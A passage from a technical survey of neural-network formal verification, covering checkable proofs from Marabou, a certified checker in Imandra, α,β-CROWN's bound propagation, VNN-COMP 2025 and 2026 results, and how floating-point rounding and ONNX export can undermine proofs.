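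Nearly all the saving comes from removing unused lemmas. Because Marabou can delete them during the search, it also finishes queries that previously ran out of memory. Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to Marabou's running time. The smallest reduction was on a small wine classifier, where the savings did not make up for the extra bookkeeping and Marabou solved slightly fewer queries than before.

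### A checker that is itself proved correct

The checker in these experiments is an ordinary C++ program that calculates with rounded numbers, so it could contain mistakes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover in which a programmer can write a program, run it and prove theorems about it. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers.

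The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, then the query at the root has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the constraints have no solution if the multipliers produce a contradiction, which is the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The other half, that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, is unnecessary here because the checker rejects the proof if Marabou fails to find them. At a split, Desmartin and colleagues had to prove that the two branches cover every solution at the parent. Any such solution has either a ReLU input of at most 0 and an output of 0, or an input of at least 0 and an output equal to it, so it is also a solution of at least one branch. If neither branch has a solution, the parent has none either.

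The user still has to trust Imandra. The theorem also covers only the equations, bounds and ReLUs at the root of the tree, so it does not rule out a mistake in translating the network or the requirement into equations. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee to the language in which people write the specification.

A more immediate gap is that Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved the soundness of the ReLU lemma rules they wrote into the Imandra checker, and they disabled these lemmas in Marabou for their tests. Marabou can work without the lemmas by splitting more often. In the running example, it would also have to split on the second ReLU. But Desmartin and colleagues consider the lemmas essential for larger queries, and lemmas make up most of the ACAS Xu proofs.

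The verified checker is also much slower. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two sets of small networks, with 137 ReLUs in one and 32 in the other, and left out proofs larger than 5 MB. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The average times were:

| | Marabou solves the query | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction (137 ReLUs) | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
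| Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues report that the Imandra checker is slower by a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, relative to Marabou's own solving time. Relative to the C++ checker, it is roughly 900 times slower on one benchmark and 8,000 times slower on the other. Neither ratio can be safely applied to larger proofs, because the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds on both benchmarks while the C++ checker's times differed by a factor of ten. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as plain lists, which are easy to prove theorems about but inefficient when most entries are 0.

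### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to get a shorter proof is to start with a smaller network. Some verifiers do this by abstraction: they merge units that have similar ranges and widen the set of possible outputs to account for the lost detail. If the smaller network has no violation, the original has none either.

Even the small running example can be simplified by removing h2. Since h2 always lies between 0 and 1, the smaller network computes h1 plus an unknown number from 0 to 1. Its output can be anything from 0 to 2, which proves that y stays below 2.5. For the claim that y stays below 1.5, however, the smaller network produces a false alarm. When x = 0.8 and the unknown number is 0.9, it outputs 1.7, while the real network outputs 0.8. The verifier then has to restore some of the detail and try again.

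A proof about the smaller network is not enough, because the units could have been merged incorrectly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. The first part shows that the smaller network has no violation. Marabou can already produce this part, since it can treat an unknown number as an extra input with lower and upper bounds. The second part shows, layer by layer, that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output the original can produce. A program checks this part by recalculating the ranges of the removed units and confirming that the smaller network allows for them.

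Elboher and colleagues designed the method for Marabou and CORA, a toolbox that merges units in this way. They expect it to shorten proofs, but they had not implemented or evaluated it when they published.

### Networks made of bits

Checkable proofs work much better for binarized networks, in which every unit outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1. Each unit outputs 1 if enough of its conditions hold. The whole network can therefore be written as a Boolean formula, with no real numbers to round, and SAT solver developers have been producing and checking proofs for such formulas for years.

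Standard SAT solvers accept only lists of clauses, and translating a network directly into clauses often makes the problem too large. A network with a few hundred units can produce millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues instead extended a solver, its proof format and its checker to handle each unit's counting rule directly. Suppose unit x4 switches on exactly when at least two of these conditions hold: x1 is true, x2 is false, x3 is true. If x4 is off, then x1 and x3 cannot both be true. The proof records this inference as a single step, and the checker confirms it by counting.

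The experiments tested robustness, meaning whether flipping a few input bits can change the network's answer. The benchmark has 125 queries with no violation. With 500 seconds allowed for each, the new solver answered all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. A leading standard solver, which works from clauses, answered 77. A third solver, which works with sums of true-or-false variables, answered 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time. The time needed to check proofs can therefore determine which method is usable.

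Yang and colleagues proved their checker correct down to the machine code that the processor runs, which leaves less to take on trust than the Imandra checker does. Running the benchmarks through the proof checker also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding. The solver sometimes rewrote a counting rule in its opposite form without updating its record of which variables to watch, and drew wrong conclusions as a result.

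The same tools can certify an estimate of how many inputs violate the requirement. When violations are common, this is more informative than knowing only that one exists. Yang and colleagues obtained certified estimates for 827 of 960 queries. Each estimate is designed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with probability at least 80%.

These results don't carry over to ordinary networks, whose units take real values. Yang and colleagues write that no fully verified proof checker exists for the usual verifiers. The Imandra checker comes close, but its lemma rules are unproved.

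### The fastest verifiers

For each box of inputs, α,β-CROWN computes a linear function that lies below the network's output and checks whether that function's lowest value is high enough. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

In principle, this method could produce certificates too, because each linear bound comes from adding inequalities with suitable multipliers, as in the sum with 1, 1 and 2 above. Gokavarapu argues that verifiers should export these multipliers as exact fractions for a separate program to check, but supports this with definitions, theorems and small examples worked by hand. A practical format would also have to cover the newer parts of α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues say include cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the bounds) and support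 for nonlinear functions other than the ReLU.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that the fastest verifiers did not yet produce such proofs. Elboher and colleagues wrote that most existing tools provided no formal proofs. Later that year, Isac and colleagues knew of only a handful of attempts to add them. They left proofs for linear relaxations, the kind of bound that α,β-CROWN depends on, to future work. Elboher and colleagues also mention research that proves a verifier's rules for calculating bounds are sound in general. Such a proof can rule out a faulty rule, but it does not give the user a certificate for a particular answer.

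For now, getting a checkable proof about an ordinary network requires a slower verifier and a smaller network. The largest network in the minimization experiments classifies handwritten digits and has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Checking its original proofs took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds it took to find them. Minimization reduced the checking time to 266 seconds. Even with five hours per query, Marabou proved only 122 of the 189 robustness queries on this network and timed out on the other 67.

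## The verification competition and the size of network it can check

Marabou can produce checkable proofs, but only for fairly small networks. The verifiers that handle larger ones compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020. Its results are a good public record of what verifiers can do in a few minutes per query.

### The rules

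Each query consists of a network in the ONNX format, a specification in VNN-LIB and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the time limits in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 queries can allow less than two minutes per query on average. The organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose a machine whose graphics processor has 24 GB of memory.

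A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 12 queries count as much as one with 1,080.

Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. If the output breaks the specification, every tool that reported a proof was wrong. This settles disagreements with little computation, but it cannot expose a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample, so the competition probably undercounts wrong answers.

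### From intervals to branch and bound

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on one design, which calculates bounds on a graphics processor and splits the query into cases when the bounds are too loose. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, whose name comes from the steps in the method's development.

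The simplest way to calculate bounds is interval bound propagation, which carries a range for each unit from layer to layer. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new ranges are

```
lower(y) = W⁺·lower(x) + W⁻·upper(x) + b
upper(y) = W⁺·upper(x) + W⁻·lower(x) + b
```

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This is the calculation that gave only y ≤ 2 for the absolute-value network, because it loses track of how h1 and h2 both depend on x.

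CROWN keeps that information by writing every bound as a linear function of the network's input. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, like the sloping lines that proved y ≤ 1 earlier. To draw these lines, CROWN needs the range of each ReLU's input. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe the usual procedure in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. The verifier first gets rough ranges from intervals, then improves them with a separate backward pass for each hidden layer that needs it, and finally bounds the output. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no approximation, because it is always on or always off.

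For an undecided ReLU the upper line is fixed, but there is a choice of lower lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z). Suppose the claim is that y is at least x/2, which is true because y is the absolute value of x. With a slope for each ReLU, the bound is

```
y − x/2  ≥  α1·x + α2·(−x) − x/2
         =  (α1 − α2 − 1/2)·x
```

For x between −1 and 1, the last expression can be as low as −|α1 − α2 − 1/2|. If both slopes have to be 0 or 1, the best result is −1/2, and the proof fails. With α1 = 1/2 and α2 = 0, the result is 0, which proves the claim. CROWN picks its slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can leave the bound looser but cannot produce a false proof.

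Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. Change the example so that the output is h1 − h2, which always equals x, and try to prove that it never exceeds x by 0.1. The bound is now

```
(h1 − h2) − x  ≤  (x + 1)/2 + α2·x − x
               =  1/2 + (α2 − 1/2)·x
```

and its highest value over the range is at least 1/2, whatever α2 is. The verifier has to split. On each side of x = 0, one ReLU is on and the other off, as before, and the excess is exactly 0. This is branch and bound: the verifier calculates a bound, splits if the bound is too weak, and repeats the process on each branch.

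β-CROWN makes the splits cheap. On the branch where the first ReLU is on, h1 = x, but a backward pass over the original range from −1 to 1 would still allow h1 = −1. The branch also supplies the fact that x ≥ 0. Subtracting β·x, for any β of at least 0, can therefore only lower the expression, so h1 ≥ x − β·x. Setting β = 1 gives h1 ≥ 0. The verifier tunes the β values together with the slopes. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, this removes the need to solve a separate linear program on every branch. What remains is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of branches at once.

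The number of branches depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits first. Davis (2026) tested lookahead, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one, and found that it consistently sped up both Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 1,600. The organizers scored the entries twice, once strictly and once with a small tolerance for rounding errors in counterexamples. The 2025 scores below are the strict ones. In 2026 the organizers ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks and announced the results in Lisbon in July.

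| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 wrong answers (strict / tolerant) | 2026 score | 2026 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 0 / 0 | 2,344 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,279 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 0 / 2 | 1,814 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 5 / 17 | 1,726 | 94 |
| NNV | 796 | 0 / 19 | 1,150 | 0 |
| CORA | 987 | 2 / 20 | 1,056 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,001 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 985 | 0 |
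| SuperSimple | – | – | 665 | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 650 | 10 |
| nnenum | 740 | 0 / 0 | 489 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 55 / 437 | 451 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track in 2025 and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026. The share fell slightly, from 95% to 94%, but the 2026 track also included several benchmarks that had been in a secondary track the year before.

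The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, and the organizers found no wrong answers.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither succeeds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Even so, the results suggest that simple searches find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and that the additional techniques in the best tools mainly help with proofs.

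### How the wrong answers came to light

Agate's 955 wrong answers came largely from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. False proofs are more worrying because a user can't detect them by running the network once.

In 2025 one benchmark, SoundnessBench, tested directly for wrong proofs. Each of its 50 queries contains a hidden violation, so any reported proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, while NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. Both tools still earned points for these proofs under the strict scoring and were penalized only under the tolerant scoring.

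The two scorings differ only in whether a counterexample may miss the violation by up to one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues added the second because the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, NNV came first under the strict scoring with 190 proofs out of 200 queries. Under the tolerant scoring, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score dropped to 0. This may be because NNV's entry included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox infers its "proofs" from sampled outputs, so they are unsound by design. On a sentence classification benchmark, 795 of them counted as correct under the strict scoring and 413 under the tolerant scoring.

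Under a compromise the organizers adopted for 2026, a counterexample that narrowly misses earns points for the tool that found it but does not count against tools that reported a proof.

Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so an error there could lead both to the same false proof. LeCates and Wu have written an independent version in another programming language. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require every tool to supply proofs of its UNSAT answers.

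### How large the networks are

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks, from the largest network to the smallest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | up to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench (artificial networks) | up to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
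| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | up to 37 million | up to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (small images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 75 of 200 queries unresolved on vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is, and the benchmark's designers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

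The size of network a verifier can check depends heavily on the size of the input region. Some VGGNet16 queries let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Several of the other very large networks have only a few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small boxes, as it does for ACAS Xu. The Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs, but all six of its queries had counterexamples, which are much easier to confirm than proofs.

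Queries that let every pixel change allow only tiny changes. The transformer queries allow a change of 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step in an ordinary digital image. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues do not give the size of the allowed changes for VGGNet16, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

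The share of unsolved queries in the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks would be lower if the images were chosen at random. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these benchmarks, left out images that plain CROWN could verify. For the transformers, the team also left out images on which a strong attack found a counterexample.

Progress from year to year is uneven. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but on CORA's benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, it solved 153 of 180 in 2025 and 152 in 2026.

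### Loose bounds and undecided ReLUs

Errors in interval bounds multiply with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns two numbers into their sum and their difference. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between −2 and 2. Applying the layer again gives twice the original numbers, so the true range is still −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats the sum and the difference as independent. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the interval bounds are −1,024 to 1,024.

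CROWN calculates this example exactly because it has no ReLUs. In a real network, each undecided ReLU adds some error. This error widens the ranges in later layers, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and adds more error. Splitting can remove the error, but each split on a ReLU doubles the number of cases on that branch, and a large image classifier can have many thousands of ReLUs.

The Relusplitter benchmark uses rewritten networks to isolate the effect of undecided ReLUs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 queries and the next best tool solved 77, even though the time limit was three times the usual one. On the original ACAS Xu networks, three tools had perfect results that year.

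### Memory

A verifier that runs on a graphics processor must also fit its data in the processor's memory. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 GB, and the coefficients of the linear bounds take more. Companies that train large language models spread the models' weights over many processors, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of their techniques to α,β-CROWN's bound calculations.

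Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculation. Using two processors instead of one cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB for a network with that one wide layer. On deeper networks, the processors would have to exchange data constantly to calculate full CROWN bounds for the hidden layers, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead, which gave sound but loose bounds. On digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, the lower bounds differed from those of a single processor by less than a millionth for two layers, 5.6 for four and 792 for six.

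The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each processor assembles a layer's full weights just before the verifier needs them, then discards them. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to the originals. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where most of the memory holds the α slopes because the verifier keeps separate slopes for every branch it is working on. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights take up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB when the verifier handles 4,096 branches at a time, so dividing the weights saved no memory. A larger CIFAR-100 network had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Handling fewer branches at once uses less memory but takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes, or the branches themselves, among processors, but had not yet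 tried either.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which calculates bounds during training. For each training image, interval bound propagation bounds the scores that any image within the chosen radius could receive, and the training procedure penalizes the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. The network therefore learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Training on interval bounds alone restricts the weights severely, so recent methods combine this penalty with an ordinary one for images that an attack has altered.

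Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained with a method of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct throughout the region. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each proof attempt.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
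|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41% | 28% | 2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 42% | 28% | 4% |

Certified training substantially reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten kinds of object, good networks with ordinary training label well over 90% of images correctly. Certified training lowers this to about 85% for a radius of 2/255 and to below 60% for 8/255. The larger radius yields proofs for only about a third of the images. Developers currently can't get both high accuracy and proofs over a wide region on this task.

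The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60%, compared with 66% for the standard one. But if every query that timed out were true, the wide network would reach almost 75% and the standard one almost 73%. So the wide network could be more robust, and the verifier could be too slow to prove it.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, so the verifier spent more than 800 hours on queries it did not resolve. Kaulen turned 60 of the queries into a benchmark for the 2026 competition, choosing more hard ones than easy ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20.

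## When a verified network runs in floating-point arithmetic

Almost all the proofs described so far are about a network that calculates with real numbers. The computer that runs the network has limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. A proof about the real-number network does not automatically hold for that function.

### Why the order of addition matters

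A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant bits, so above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls between two of them, and the computer rounds it down to 2^53. Adding the same three terms in different orders therefore gives different results:

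```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1
```

Precision can also change the result. The 32-bit format, which most networks use, has 24 significant bits, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A unit with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 products. A single processor core may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor divides them among parallel threads and combines the partial sums, sometimes in an order that varies from run to run. The order can also depend on the software library and on how many inputs the network processes at once. Because the order affects rounding, a counterexample in the competition could pass on one machine and narrowly fail on another.

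The differences between floating-point and exact arithmetic are usually tiny, but they can break a specification. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, and at x ≈ 15.0000029 it returns about 0.9374999. When the computer adds 1 to the second input, it rounds the sum up to about 16.0000038. The denominator then grows proportionally more than the numerator, so the quotient falls.

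### Theoretical and practical soundness

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting range always contains the output of the real-valued network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call this theoretical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and distinguish it from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs that a computer can produce. Write f for the real-valued network and r(x, E) for the set of outputs that are possible when the network runs on input x in environment E. The environment includes the hardware, the software, the precision and the order of operations. A verifier that reports "proved" has to guarantee:

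```
theoretical soundness:  for every x in X,
                        f(x) has property P

practical soundness:    for every x in X that E can represent,
                        every output in r(x, E) has property P
```

The three-term sum shows how a verifier can be sound for real arithmetic but not for floating-point arithmetic. If it calculates (2^53 − 2^53) + 1, no step needs rounding, so it reports the range [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. But a computer that calculates (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 outputs 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier uses this second order too, it has to widen 2^53 + 1 to the range [2^53, 2^53 + 2]. Subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2], which contains both results.

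Szász and his co-authors prove that if an environment allows every order of addition, there are always inputs and an order for which the verifier's range misses an output that the environment can produce. The proof uses plain sums, which every network contains and on which CROWN's bounds reduce to interval arithmetic. A verifier would be safe if it followed the orders that give the lowest and highest floating-point results. But sorting the terms by size does not reliably find those orders, and the authors suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

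Exact arithmetic in the verifier, which the Imandra checker uses, doesn't help, because it gives a more reliable answer about the real-valued network, not the deployed floating-point network. The three authors found that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound. They propose no replacement, but expect the problem to be manageable in a deterministic environment, where a verifier can follow the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network.

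### Verifying the code that runs

One way to follow the same arithmetic rules as the running network is to verify the program that implements it. A C program can specify the order of operations, and many software verifiers for C model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew most of the correct answers in advance because they had either tried every possible 32-bit input or designed the program to have a particular answer. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

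On average, the verifiers gave the right answer on 11% of the programs, a wrong answer on 3%, and no answer on the rest. The table shows averages for each kind of program.

| Kind of program | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, 2 to 10 values wide | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a bounded rate of change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
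| Networks that encode logic problems | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks (error correction) | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks from the 2022 competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density networks from the 2022 competition | 35 | 0% | 0% |

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the most of any tool that made no mistakes. But on the networks that encode logic problems, it solved none with more than eight variables, while the benchmark goes up to 144.

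Many of the wrong answers involved functions such as the exponential, because the C standard leaves their exact results to each implementation. Supplying source code for these functions removed nearly all the false alarms from CBMC and one other tool, but made ESBMC slightly worse and led PeSCo to make more mistakes.

Later versions have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 right answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 right and none wrong. Software verifiers check what matters here, which is how the network behaves in floating-point arithmetic, but so far they can do this only for very small networks.

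### Adding an allowance for rounding

One can also keep the proof about the real-valued network and add an allowance for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a simple kind of robustness certificate. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Distance here is Euclidean, not the largest change in any one coordinate. For a classifier, the relevant output is the margin, the winning label's score minus a rival's. If the margin at x is greater than L × ε for every rival, every input within ε of x gets the same label. One calculates a suitable L from the weights once, and checking each image then takes milliseconds.

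Since L is a worst case over all inputs, most certificates have some slack, which might be enough to cover the rounding error. To test this, Murray looked for false certificates from an existing certifier that has a machine-checked correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions. Murray found some on three image classifiers, where a certified input had a differently classified input within the certified radius, but the radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks.

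The result changed when Murray altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search found false certificates for 24 of the approved images. It found 204 and 370 on the other two classifiers, which were altered in the same way. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor risk for 32-bit networks trained in the normal way, but a serious one if the user can't trust whoever supplied the weights.

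Increasing L cannot solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps L for the real-valued network and separately bounds the gap between real and computed margins. Let E1 be the bound on this gap at x, and E2 the bound for every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

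```
computed margin at x′  ≥  real margin at x′ − E2
                       ≥  real margin at x − L × ε − E2
                       ≥  computed margin at x − E1 − L × ε − E2
```

If the computed margin minus L × ε and the two allowances is positive for every rival label, the certificate holds for the network as it runs. For example, if the computed margin is 0.5, L × ε is 0.3 and each allowance is 0.01, the result is 0.18.

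The allowances come from a layer-by-layer calculation. Each layer scales the error it receives and adds some of its own. When a unit adds n products, the new error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. For 1,000 products, this is about 0.006% of that sum. Numbers very close to zero need a small extra term. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the order doesn't need to be known, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order.

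Murray tested the method on networks with five to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 units. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the allowances.

| Task | Real arithmetic | With rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
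| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the inputs are about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while L × ε grows with the radius. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

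With measurements, the method kept at least 98% of the correct, certified answers on four of the five image networks and 77% on CIFAR-10. ERAN, the only comparable public tool that Murray knows of, kept almost all of them on MNIST but only 1% to 70% on the other four networks, even though Murray's test undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. Neither tool certified any answers in 16-bit arithmetic.

The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, a theorem prover, but the certifier is a separate Python program that hasn't been proved correct. Murray used AI tools to write both. That matters little for the proof, because Rocq checks it, but users have to rely on Murray's tests and audits of the Python program. The theory also assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it doesn't yet cover hardware that fuses several operations into one.

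### How export can change the network

Even a perfect account of rounding is useless if the verifier receives the wrong network. Engineers usually write and train a network in PyTorch, then export it to an ONNX file for the verifier. As George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, point out, an exporter that works by tracing runs the program once and records the operations it sees, so it can miss the ones that other inputs would trigger. Suppose someone writes the absolute-value function with an "if":

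```
def f(x):
    if x > 0:
        return x
    return -x
```

If the exporter traces this program at x = 0.8, it records only "return x". A verifier could then correctly prove that the exported network's output never exceeds its input. The original program violates this property at x = −0.3, where it returns 0.3.

Other mismatches are harder to notice. ONNX operator definitions come in numbered versions, so the meaning of a file depends on which version a tool applies. Tools may also differ in how they pad the edges of an image, or in the dimension along which they add a list of constants. The file still loads and the verifier still produces a proof, but the proof is about a different network.

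ONNX also does not specify the order of arithmetic operations, so one file can correspond to several floating-point programs. Manino and colleagues translated competition benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples. For two of the 208 properties with known violations, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C version, and they dropped both properties.

### One definition for running and proving

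George and colleagues built TorchLean, a framework inside Lean, to avoid having separate versions of the network. Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The user writes a network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix products and ReLUs. Each node's type includes the dimensions of its data, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions.

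The same graph can then be read with different kinds of numbers. These are the results for the absolute-value network:

| Kind of number | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 32-bit floats | 0.800000012, the closest to 0.8 | 0.800000012 |
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Affine bounds (linear functions of x) | x from −1 to 1 | at most (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1 |
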